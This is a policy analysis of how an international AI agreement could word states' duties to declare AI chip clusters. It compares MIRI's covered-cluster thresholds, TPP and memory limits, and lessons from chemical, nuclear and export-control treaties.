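Tonnage is also a poor guide to which plants a government could convert to make weapons. A site that makes 50,000 tonnes of acetone around the clock is on the list, but a small factory that changes products every month and makes 150 tonnes a year may not be. The small factory is probably easier to adapt, and a few tonnes of nerve agent would be a serious weapon. The lower threshold for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine reduces this problem, and inspectors concentrate on plants that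 make them. More detailed declarations would help the agency choose which plants to inspect, but companies would have to reveal more about their products.

The agency carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and plans to return to that number in 2027. Its head has warned that travel costs and poor security may prevent it from completing even the 210 planned for 2026.

### Syria and the declaration of weapons

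States must declare weapons as well as factories, and what counts as a weapon depends on its intended purpose. Within 30 days of joining, a state must report whether it has any chemical weapons, where they are and how many. It must also report facilities used since 1946 to produce them or primarily to develop them. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, and a state need not declare a cylinder of it used at a waterworks. If the state's air force intends to drop that cylinder on a town, however, it is a chemical weapon and the state must declare it.

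Syria joined in 2013, during its civil war, and its declaration has never been confirmed. By the end of 2024 it had submitted 20 amendments, which added a weapons factory, four research facilities, work on six more chemical agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. The agency had raised 26 issues and considered only seven resolved. Its head reported that the declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete".

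The government fell in December 2024, and its successors gave inspectors much better access. By March 2026 inspectors had visited 20 locations and collected tens of thousands of pages of documents, which supported their earlier conclusion that the old government had withheld information. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the program. The same 19 issues remained open.

Former Syrian weapons experts also told the agency about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said a scrapyard had destroyed them the month before. The OPCW's head said only that the cylinders "could be declared as chemical weapons". Their destruction will make it harder to establish what they were for.

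Syria's case does not prove that purpose is a bad basis for a declaration, because the old government concealed its program and could have hidden listed items just as easily. The broad definition may even have helped the agency, since Syria could not excuse an omission by saying that the item was not on a list. But the definition gave inspectors no independent total to compare with the declaration, and much of the new evidence became available only after the government had changed.

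### Purpose in the ban, quantities in the declaration

A purpose-based declaration is hardest to get from the states that matter most, because a government with a secret weapons program would have to confess to it. The rule for industry avoids this problem. A government that plans to make nerve agent in a pesticide factory can truthfully report the factory's address and last year's output, which gives inspectors a place to visit. If it leaves the factory out, inspectors can establish a violation by showing that the factory made more than 200 tonnes, without having to prove the purpose of the production.

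The drafters therefore defined the ban by purpose, so that it covers new weapons, and based industry declarations on quantities that a plant manager can look up. An AI agreement could do the same. It could prohibit certain kinds of training on any hardware, and require states to declare hardware by a measurable amount, such as a cluster's total computing power. A government that was secretly breaking the training ban could still declare its cluster truthfully, but it would have to tell inspectors where the cluster is.

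## Can AI compute be declared by total capability instead of by item?

A chip rule modelled on the chemical treaty's tonnage limits would set a threshold for each site's total capability, however weak the individual chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that argues for halting work on superintelligence, has made the most detailed attempt to write such a rule. Its draft treaty has two versions, one on the website If Anyone Builds It and a newer one in the paper by Scher and colleagues. Both are based on the "covered chip cluster".

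### The covered chip cluster

In the web version, a covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. That is 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are physically co-located
- the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

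The drafters' examples of what is covered include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. Two such servers hold exactly 16 H100s and are not covered.

Chips don't need to be networked to be co-located, so boxed chips in a warehouse count. In the paper's version, surplus and even broken chips also count until the agreement's technical body certifies that they have been destroyed. Otherwise a state could leave a cluster out of its declaration by calling it scrap.

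Each state must submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days after the agreement enters into force. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A site's total capability therefore determines only whether the state must declare it. For each declared site, the state must itemize the hardware in far more detail than the chemical treaty requires for an acetone plant.

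Parts of the definition are too broad. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" would include all the chips in a country. The drafters cannot mean this, because another paragraph lets small stocks stay where they are as long as nobody combines or networks them. The bandwidth condition is also too broad because it adds connections together. Two hundred unrelated laboratories, each with an internet connection of 1 gigabit per second, would exceed the threshold of 25 gigabits per second. In their notes, Scher and colleagues explain that 25 gigabits per second is faster than connections outside data centers, which suggests that they meant a single link. They could specify the bandwidth between any two servers.

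The condition about shared workloads sets no minimum connection speed, so it also covers sites that share a training run over a slow connection. But this part of the aggregate threshold is in effect an end-use clause, so officials can apply it only if they know what the chips are doing.

### Why the newer version also counts memory

The paper version also makes a cluster declarable if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

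The change follows a recommendation from inside MIRI. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled training runs spread over many small sites and concluded that developers could exceed the draft treaty's training limits without any site exceeding 16 H100-equivalents. A limit on speed alone barely restricts the size of the model each site can hold. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of one such project by roughly half. Evasion would still be possible, but the extra sites would require more purchases and staff, which would raise the chance of detection.

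The memory limit also changes how many chips a site can have before the state must declare it. The counts below follow from the specifications in Rahman's paper.

| Chip | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 51 | 17 |
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 17 | 9 |
| One GPU of a GB200 system | 8 | 7 |
| Google TPU v6e | 18 | 41 |

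As hardware improves, a fixed limit applies to smaller and more ordinary owners. An owner of H100s can have two eight-chip servers without exceeding either limit, but one server with eight GPUs of the GB200 generation would exceed both. Rahman expects the memory limit to impose little burden because standard servers fall well below it. However, Rahman's example server has 640 gigabytes, and newer ones have more than twice that.

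The definitions of memory also differ slightly. Rahman proposed counting only high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive kind in data center chips, so that studios rendering films on ordinary graphics cards would not be covered. Scher and colleagues wrote "accelerator memory", which could also include the memory in ordinary graphics cards.

### What counts as an AI chip?

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialized circuits designed primarily for AI computations. These chips include GPUs, TPUs, neural processing units (NPUs) and perhaps other hardware that someone could repurpose. A bracketed note leaves the precise definition to a future annex.

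The commentary concedes that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and relies instead on the capacity of the whole cluster. But that capacity is the sum of the capacities of the cluster's AI chips, so an official can't calculate it without knowing which chips are AI chips.

The limit would cover some places that inspectors have no reason to visit. Many new laptops contain an NPU. One that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 320 TPP, so 800 such laptops in an office building come to 256,000 TPP, which is over the limit. A gaming café with 85 computers would also exceed it if each had a graphics card of 3,000 TPP.

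The simplest remedy is to add a parameter entry beneath the aggregate threshold: a floor, so that only chips above a certain TPP count toward the total. With a floor of 4,800 TPP, a hall full of slightly slower chips would add nothing to the total, as under the US rule of November 2026, whose 12 million TPP trigger counts only listed chips. A floor of 1,600 TPP would exclude the laptops but include chips like Nvidia's H20.

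Drafters can set a low per-chip floor under an aggregate threshold, because the state would report only the places that have many chips above it. A standalone parameter entry at 1,600 TPP would oblige the state to find and report every chip above that speed. Designers could still aim below 1,600, but a buyer would then need about ten chips to match one H100.

#### Gaming hardware

A floor of 1,600 would not exclude the gaming café, and no performance limit can cleanly separate gaming GPUs from data center GPUs. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on building verification features into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that Nvidia's best gaming GPUs are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its best data center GPUs, and are arguably better value.

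Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think an agreement could exempt consumer GPUs. They expect intelligence agencies and data center inspectors to notice quickly if a state or a large company began using these GPUs on a large scale, and they doubt that enough of them exist for a large stockpile. The exemption would depend on governments making reasonable efforts to keep any one buyer from accumulating the GPUs, for example by asking distributors to prove that a random sample had gone to ordinary consumers.

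Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, but they warn that better hardware and lower-bandwidth training methods will allow the same amount of computing to run on them. Exempting consumer GPUs may therefore become unsafe, even if it is safe today.

It would also bring back the question of what a manufacturer designed a chip for. A company could sell nearly the same processor as a gaming card and as a data center accelerator, and buyers who wanted to avoid declaring it would choose the gaming version. Drafters could instead base the exemption on where the cards are used, for instance by counting gaming cards only where one owner has more than 500 in a building. The café would then not have to declare its cards, but the owner of a warehouse full of them would.

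### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only three limit the speed of a cluster: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025). The last two each require operators to have a licence above one limit and prohibit anyone from exceeding a second, higher limit. The table converts these limits into H100s at 990 trillion operations per second each and adds the reporting limit from a US executive order.

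| Source | Operations per second | Approximate H100s | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Declaration and monitoring |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 | 101 | Licence |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,010 | Licence |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 | 10,100 | Prohibited |
| Aguirre | 10^20 | 101,000 | Prohibited |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 | 101,000 | Report to the US government |

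Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, is the only entry in the table that a government adopted. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The department was to define such a cluster, and until it did, the order's interim definition applied (Federal Register, 2023). To count as a cluster, a set of machines had to be in a single data center, be connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A company with two linked data centers of 60,000 H100s each would have owed no report on either, because neither reached 10^20 alone. Under MIRI's conditions, which are joined by "or", the two would count together if the link was fast enough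 or they shared workloads. Each would also be far over MIRI's limit by itself.

The order also did not specify a number format for counting operations, as Data Center Dynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. An H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the limit could have meant 101,000 H100s or about half as many, an ambiguity that TPP avoids.

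In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule with the same total but a connection speed of 300 gigabits per second. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, companies would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months. It would be useful to include plans in an international declaration too, because a large cluster takes months to build and other parties could ask about it before it was running.

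### Is 16 too low?

MIRI's limit is about 6,300 times lower than the executive order's, and some readers of the draft have objected that it is far stricter than necessary. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, close to the largest known in 2025, would take 16 H100s about 2,000 years at half their peak speed. Even if new methods made training ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years. On this view, an agreement could exempt clusters of that size.

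The drafters respond that their treaty prohibits much smaller training runs. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval above 10^22. They also assume that training uses 8-bit numbers, which roughly halves the time. On this basis, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. A developer could thus carry out a small run on undeclared chips, but a prohibited one would be impractical. With 64 H100s, the prohibited run would take only six months.

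They also give practical reasons. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the rule by accident. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because small sites are difficult to find. Even so, they think the technical body might have to reduce the limit to eight. According to a footnote in the web version, their book described eight as clearly safe.

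The reply justifies a limit of 16 H100s for a treaty that bans training above 10^24 operations, but not for every agreement. If governments wanted to restrict only training runs near the 2025 frontier, they could set the limit at 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about 16 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, even with 8-bit numbers. The higher limit would also leave each state with far fewer sites to declare.

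Any number will need revision, however. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, two years of progress would let 16 H100s produce in less than three months a result that takes them two years today.

The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. This would be much faster than the procedure for the nuclear annexes, although either country could block a permanent change.

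If the limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, states would have to declare many sites that they had never recorded. Aarne and Petrie suggest a comparatively low limit for registering data center chips, because a registry costs little to run and makes it much easier to extend oversight later. A state could prepare by keeping a national register of clusters above four H100-equivalents, for example, and declaring only those above 16.

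Scher and colleagues also discuss phasing in the duty to declare. States might have ten days to declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another thirty for those above 10,000, and so on. Verifiers would have time to build up their capacity, but a state could use the delay to hide its smaller clusters.

### One inventory, four declarations

A hypothetical state applies each of the four model duties in turn. The first lists named models (H100, GB200 and TPU v6e), the second uses a parameter entry at 4,800 TPP, the third uses an end-use clause for AI training, and the fourth sets an aggregate threshold of more than 16 H100-equivalents and counts gaming GPUs as accelerators.

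| Hardware | Named models | Parameter entry | End-use clause | Aggregate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 H100s in one hall, running finished models for customers | Declare | Declare | Nothing owed | Declare |
| 20 unconnected sites with 16 H100s each, training small models for one company | Declare | Declare | Declare | Nothing owed |
| 108 chips of 2,368 TPP in one room, training a language model | Nothing owed | Nothing owed | Declare | Declare |
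| 2,000 gaming GPUs of 3,000 TPP, ten in each of 200 separate laboratories, training small models | Nothing owed | Nothing owed | Declare | Nothing owed |
| 1,000 H100s in storage, for which a ministry has no plans yet | Declare | Declare | Nothing owed | Declare |
| 800 H100s in another country, rented by a local company for training | Nothing owed | Nothing owed | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
| **H100-equivalents declared, out of 5,715 on the territory** | 5,320 | 5,320 | 715 | 5,016 |
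| **Places to report** | 22 | 22 | 221 | 3 |

The aggregate threshold covers 88 percent of the state's computing power with three entries. The closed lists cover 93 percent, but officials have to find 19 more places. The end-use clause requires by far the most work but covers about an eighth of the total, because the state's largest cluster is not used for training. These proportions depend on the invented numbers, but the pattern should hold wherever most chips are in a few large data centers.

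None of the 20 small sites is declarable under the aggregate threshold, because each has 16 H100s and the duty begins above 16 H100-equivalents. Each site also has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the newer MIRI measure doesn't cover it either. If the company added one chip at each site, the state would have to declare all 340 chips. Changing the wording to "16 or more" would cover the current sites, but a company could still avoid declaration by keeping 15 H100s at each site.

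One paragraph of the MIRI draft requires states to declare sets with a capacity greater than 16, and another lets sets with a capacity of "less than 16" remain outside declared facilities. Neither covers a set of exactly 16, which would probably be common because operators often buy H100s in servers of eight.

The 108 slower chips each have the same TPP as Nvidia's H20, which is less than half the parameter limit, so neither closed list covers them. Together they total 255,744 TPP, which exceeds the aggregate threshold. With 107 chips, the total would be 253,376, which is below the threshold in MIRI's web version (253,440) but above the one in the paper (253,184), because the two versions use slightly different figures for the H100. The memory limit would cover a much smaller group. The H20 has more memory than the H100, so even 16 H20s exceed 1,280 gigabytes.

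A laboratory with ten gaming GPUs has 30,000 TPP, or about two H100-equivalents, far below the threshold. If someone moved all 2,000 GPUs into one hall, they would total 379 H100-equivalents and the state would have to declare them. An annex that excluded gaming cards from the definition of AI chips would exempt even that hall. The end-use clause covers the scattered cards only if officials ask 200 laboratories what they do with them.

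An end-use clause does not apply until someone intends to use the chips for a particular purpose, so the ministry can keep 1,000 stored H100s out of the declaration by postponing its decision on how to use them. Under the other wordings, the ministry's plans do not matter.

All four duties cover only hardware on the state's own territory, so the state would not have to declare chips rented abroad. The host country would have to declare them under either closed list, and probably under the aggregate threshold. Its declaration would show where the chips are but not who is using them. The November 2026 US rule deals with this by taking the customer into account. An agreement could require states to report large foreign rentals by their own companies, but verifiers would then have to avoid counting the same chips twice.

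### Splitting and dispersal

The 20 small sites illustrate the evasion route specific to totals, which is to divide hardware into groups small enough that each falls below the threshold. The owner doesn't have to redesign a chip or lie about its use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a training run among several cloud providers to financial structuring, in which people break up payments so that each stays below a bank's reporting limit.

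MIRI's draft forbids states from splitting up chips to bring a cluster below the limit. This would cover a government that broke up an existing cluster of 320 H100s. It would not clearly cover a company that bought its chips in groups of 16 and never had a larger cluster to break up. The company may also have a good reason for its layout, such as keeping data close to customers.

Training across separate sites is less efficient because the chips exchange data more slowly. Scher and Thiergart do not expect this to deter governments. They suggest that a state determined to violate an agreement could easily tolerate a penalty of around 30 percent for dividing a training run among 20 data centers. They conclude that if developers can pool small clusters, verifiers need to monitor those too.

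Drafters have several ways to add up scattered chips, and each has its own cost.

**Counting by site** is the easiest to check, because an inspector can walk through a building and count. But it misses the 20 small sites, and drafters must still say whether a site is a room, a building or a campus. It can also add together chips that belong to unrelated owners. If 30 tenants of a shared data center have four H100s each, the building holds 120 and is declarable, although the landlord may not know what is in the tenants' locked cabinets.

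**Counting by network** would cover the 20 sites if they worked together. But an operator can connect or disconnect sites without moving any hardware, so a complete declaration could become incomplete within hours. Verifiers would also struggle to detect the connections. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but acknowledges that competent adversaries might get around this. Rahman rates the effectiveness of such monitoring as very low and does not recommend it.

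**Counting by owner** would cover the 20 sites whether or not they were connected, since one company owns all 320 chips. It would also cover a hospital chain with a single H100 in each of 40 hospitals. A company could divide its chips among subsidiaries or friendly firms, so officials would need to trace ownership, as BIS does when it looks for a buyer's ultimate parent. The rule could be simpler for a state's own hardware. Counting all ministries and agencies as one owner would prevent a government from staying below the limit by giving each of them 16 chips.

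A minimum size per site would exempt the hospitals. The nuclear rule for uranium similarly adds up only those smaller stocks that exceed one ton. An AI agreement could add up only those of an owner's sites that have at least four H100-equivalents. The company would then have to declare its 20 sites, and the 40 hospitals would be exempt. The company could avoid declaring by splitting its 320 H100s into sites of three chips, but it would need 107 sites.

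Lowering the threshold for everyone would also make splitting harder, but Barnett warns that it would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive. At a threshold of eight H100-equivalents, each of the 20 sites would have to be declared, along with all other two-server installations in the country.

The most thorough remedy is to register every chip, regardless of where it is or how few its owner has. Rahman recommends combining a chip registry with technology that verifies each chip's location, and expects this to be highly effective against private evaders, moderately effective against states and not very burdensome. But many chips already in use don't support location verification, and without it a registry would depend on owners reporting honestly. Scher and colleagues considered registering all chips and sales above one H100-equivalent but decided against it because they expect few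 chips to be left outside declared clusters. In their draft, they propose only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. A register of every chip would again need a parameter entry to define which chips belong in it, and the aggregate threshold would then mainly determine which sites inspectors monitor.

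## Does a declaring state know what it owes?

The case for wording the duty to declare as exactly as possible rests on the practical needs of the declaring state. Its officials have to turn a sentence in a treaty into a list of particular buildings and chips. They need to know in advance what to report, since companies rarely keep records that nobody has asked for. They also have to write the duty into national law, because companies own most of the hardware and don't have to open their inventories unless the law requires it. If a rival accuses the state of leaving something out, its diplomats need a text they can cite.

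Exact wording matters mainly for less obvious sites, because a large data center that openly trains language models belongs in the declaration under almost any wording. If the treaty is vague, a legislature can make national law more precise. Exact wording also takes a long time to negotiate, and it may be wrong.

### When to settle the meaning in advance

Lawyers distinguish rules, which have a fixed content before anyone acts, from standards, which get much of their content when a judge or official applies them afterwards. A speed limit of 100 kilometers per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they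 are also more likely to follow it.

A precise rule is therefore more worthwhile when many people have to apply it. Suppose negotiators spend 2,000 working days on a precise list entry, or 200 on a general clause. Deciding whether a site is declarable then takes one day under the entry and four under the clause. The entry takes 1,800 more days to write but saves three days per decision, so it makes up the difference after 600 decisions. Twenty states with thirty sites each would reach that number in their first declarations. But if new technology forces the parties to spend another 2,000 days renegotiating the entry every two years, it takes about 667 decisions to make up for each renegotiation. These numbers are invented, but they show why precision suits common, stable hardware better than rare or fast-changing hardware.

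Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards does not match the distinction between lists and catch-alls. An aggregate threshold is a catch-all but also a rule, because the number is in the text. An end-use clause is closer to a standard. A closed list can also contain standards, as the nuclear annexes do wherever an entry depends on whether an item was "especially designed or prepared" for a particular use.

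A precise rule can also be too complicated. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, points out that complex rules separate harmful from harmless behavior better but take more effort to understand, so some people will choose not to learn them. That is a serious problem for a declaration, which depends on self-reporting. Nvidia's lawyers can master the density test and the marketing exemption in the US entry for AI chips, but a university's computing office might not try. A single low threshold for chip speed would cover more harmless chips, but the reports would probably contain fewer mistakes.

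### Breach without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states rarely violate treaties deliberately. They assume that states generally intend to keep their agreements, though they concede that nobody can prove or disprove this. They attribute many apparent breaches to ambiguous language, a government's inability to do what it promised, or the time that large changes take. On this view, unclear wording can lead a state into an apparent breach it did not intend, as well as give it an excuse for a deliberate one.

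Treaties can be ambiguous because drafters cannot foresee every case and circumstances change after they finish. Sometimes drafters do foresee a dispute but cannot resolve it, so they agree on wording that each side can read in its own way. This leaves a "zone of ambiguity" in which it is hard to say what the treaty permits.

Such a zone can last for decades. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives all parties a right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment for it. According to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), developing states argue that export controls violate this article. The United States has replied that the right is not unconditional and that suppliers may first assess the proliferation risk. France once argued that the right covers only non-sensitive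 items. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and China was still bringing resolutions on the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2024, although it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Chayes and Chayes think a treaty can be too detailed. Lawyers often infer that a text which names some things excludes the rest, so every added detail can create a loophole. If the text is very long, only a few experts may be able to understand it. When the parties trust those who will apply the treaty, a general standard may serve its purpose better than many detailed rules. Their example of durable general language is the North Atlantic Treaty, but its members are allies. Rivals that declared AI hardware to one another would have much less of the trust that a general standard needs.

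### Do officials read a list in the same way?

A closed list is less certain than it looks, because several people have to interpret an entry before it affects a real object. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) follows an entry from the negotiators to a translator, a company, a licensing officer and finally a customs official, each of whom has to decide whether the words fit the object.

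Translation alone can change an entry's scope. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, lists unmanned aerial vehicles. In Russian the entry also covered model aircraft, so the members added a note to exempt them. The EU's version of the list did not include the note. An entry on parachutes used both "rangers", an American term, and "paratroopers", a British one, until a 2009 revision replaced both with "parachutists". In an AI agreement, words such as "co-located" and "cluster" would also have to keep their meaning in translation.

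National authorities also disagree about whether a control list is definitive. The World Nuclear Association's *Good Practice in the Compliance and Licensing of Nuclear Exports* (2015) summarizes a survey of the trade body's members. Several respondents reported that some authorities treated parts of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List as only indicative. Britain and France tended to control more items than Germany, although all three had agreed to the same list. The survey drew only 20 replies, from 12 countries, and exporters have an interest in complaining about inconsistency. But the outdated standard for coolant pumps in the nuclear annexes raises the same question.

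These differences can interfere with safety work. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organizes safety reviews among power plants, complained that some of its employees could not join reviews because of their own countries' policies. The association blamed differing national interpretations of multilateral controls, according to WorldECR's *Export controls might be dangerous* (2019).

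Evans observes that a detailed list gives companies more room to argue that their product falls outside it and makes it harder for them to tell whether it does. Listing products by name would avoid some of these problems, but a company could escape the list by renaming its product.

Names can also mislead honest officials. Suppose a manufacturer sells a slower card, rated at 12,000 TPP, under the H100 name. Twenty of these cards total 240,000 TPP, or about 15 H100-equivalents. If the threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, an official who counts cards by name would declare them, but one who adds up their TPP would not.

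The best evidence that lists give certainty comes from entries whose criteria officials can measure. Nvidia could design the H20 to fall below the American limits only because it knew exactly where they were. Aarne and Petrie argue that the revised US entry of October 2023 largely replaced lawful circumvention with smuggling, which overstates the entry's coverage, given the H20. But widespread smuggling does suggest that traders know which chips need a licence. People without the data sheet lack this certainty, which is why BIS presumes that foundries' advanced chips are controlled.

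### Thresholds and end uses

Only one of the two kinds of catch-all can fairly be called vague, though critics often describe catch-alls in general that way. Officials have to look in different places to find out what their state must declare, depending on which of the four wordings is used.

| Wording | What officials must find out | Who or what can tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Named models | The product name of each chip | Invoices and labels |
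| Parameter entry | The speed of each type of chip | The manufacturer's data sheet |
| Aggregate threshold | The number and speed of the chips, and which of them form one cluster | The operator's inventory and network plans |
| End-use clause | What each user does, or plans to do, with the chips | The users |

Under an aggregate threshold, officials calculate a total by multiplying and adding. They may still disagree about a rounded figure, but that would affect few sites. The limits in MIRI's two drafts, for example, differ by 256 TPP, which is less than the score of one new laptop with an AI processor. Disputes about which chips count, or whether two linked halls are one cluster, could affect far more hardware. Drafters can settle most of these disputes by setting minimum chip and connection speeds in the text. The answer then stays the same until someone moves or reconnects the equipment.

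An end-use clause raises questions that no inventory can answer. A model sentence that covers hardware "used to train AI models" leaves at least these cases open:

- A company runs a finished chatbot all day and adjusts it on customers' data for two hours each night.
- A laboratory uses one cluster to write practice problems and another to train a model on them.
- A cloud provider rents chips to a customer whose work it cannot see.

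The second case is common, because developers now train models partly on text that other models produce. The cluster that generates the problems only runs a finished model, but the training depends on its output. Acting in good faith, one official might declare both clusters and another might declare only the training cluster.

It may even be unclear who the user is. British exporters sometimes sell nuclear fuel to a fabricator, which packs it into rods and sells them to a power plant. According to an account quoted in WorldECR (2020), Britain treats the fabricator as the end-user, while some other countries look to the power plant, and these are "legitimate differences of interpretation". AI hardware has an owner, a data center operator, often a reseller, and a customer who writes the software. If one country asks the operator how it uses the hardware and another asks the final customer,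 the same kind of data center could appear in one declaration and not in the other.

A knowledge requirement like the one in export controls would remove some of this uncertainty, but it would reward a state for not asking. Drafters could instead define training narrowly, for example as any run above 10^22 operations that changes a model's parameters. Purpose would then matter less and the clause would work more like a threshold, but officials would still depend on users to report their runs.

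### From treaty to national law

Treaties bind states, but a duty to declare AI hardware would mostly concern private companies. Chayes and Chayes describe the same problem in environmental treaties. A government that promises to cut sulfur emissions has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them against power stations and drivers. It may take all the formal steps and still miss the target.

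The American rules for nuclear declarations show how long the legal steps can take. The United States signed its additional protocol in June 1998. The Senate gave its consent in March 2004, and the president signed the implementing law in December 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) took effect that October and required companies to report by 1 December, a month later. Most of the ten-year delay had to do with legislation and security, so clearer wording alone would not have removed it. But without the regulations, the government had no general way to collect the facts it needed. It avoided an early breach by not bringing the protocol into force until its law was ready. The 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for the first registers are realistic only if states have passed their laws beforehand.

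Changes to a list also take time to reach companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group finished a review of its lists in June 2013 with 53 changes. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, then had to consult on changing its own regulations, as its *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations* explains. Until such amendments take effect, a company can follow national law and still apply an outdated list.

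Penalties also limit how broadly a state can define the hardware in its own law. In many legal systems, courts will not punish a company for breaking a rule whose meaning it could not have foreseen. If a legislature copied "hardware used to train AI models" into a criminal statute, prosecutors would risk losing the first contested case. The legislature would probably choose something narrower, such as "clusters whose operators use them mainly for training". The treaty would then cover a cluster that spends 30 percent of its time on training, but the statute would not. The operator would not have to report the cluster, so the state would lack the information to declare it, and its declaration would be incomplete even though nobody had lied.

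National drafters also fill gaps that negotiators left. The protocol does not define "scale of operations", and under the American regulations companies report it as a brief description and their estimated current annual production. Another government could reasonably ask for less, so two honest declarations under the same article may not be comparable.

Clear wording does not help a government that lacks the means to apply it. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption of certain chemicals. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. Similarly, a state with no register of data centers and no staff who can read a network plan gains little from knowing that it must report every chip above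 4,800 TPP.

### How states can exploit vagueness

A vague duty exposes an honest state to accusations it cannot answer. During the Cold War, the United States accused the Soviet Union every year of numerous violations of arms control treaties. Chayes and Chayes regard all but one of these charges as contestable, meaning that a detached observer could not readily have said who was right. Under an end-use clause, a rival could point to any large undeclared cluster and allege that someone trains models there. The accused state could show what the operator had reported, but it could hardly prove what every customer had done. It might protect itself by declaring every doubtful case, but it would then expose more of its companies and military sites than the agreement required.

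The one exception was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which shows how the opposite abuse can develop. The treaty limiting missile defenses required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union first placed some as far as 400 kilometers from the border, which was arguably still the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. A state that wanted to hide training could similarly start by leaving out clusters that only adjust finished models and then, if nobody objected, leave out clusters that train new models on the outputs of old ones.

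A government can also be careful and sincere and still leave its rivals unsure whether it is complying. When the Reagan administration developed space-based missile defenses, a special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against detailed internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret and often depended on features that outsiders could not observe. They doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Parties to an AI agreement could reduce this problem by sharing with one another the national rules they use to decide what counts as training or as a cluster.

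Exact wording leaves less room for both abuses, but it doesn't stop a state from exploiting the text. Chayes and Chayes quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that people may deliberately go as close to a legal line as they can without crossing it. A state with 16 H100s at each of 20 sites would be doing this with MIRI's threshold. Its rivals could object, but they would at least know that the dispute was about a gap in the rule, not about the facts.

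### Making the duty clearer, and what it costs

Drafters can leave some words general and add procedures that settle their meaning later. One such procedure is an advance ruling, in which an authority tells someone before a deadline whether a duty applies. An American company unsure whether it must report an activity under the nuclear rules can send BIS a written description. Under eCFR's *Assistance in determining your obligations*, the current text of the regulation, BIS answers in writing within ten business days, or returns the request and identifies what is missing.

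Quick answers require enough specialists. Companies in the World Nuclear Association's survey waited between 15 and 120 days for licences to export dual-use nuclear equipment, a different kind of decision but one that needs similar expertise. A national ruling also doesn't bind the verifier, so a company could follow its government's ruling and the verifier could still accuse the state of failing to declare. States could ask the verifier directly, but a question about a real site reveals that the site exists. If the verifier accepted hypothetical questions instead, a state looking for loopholes could ask a series of them to find out exactly what it could leave undeclared. Publishing the answers would at least let everyone else see those limits too.

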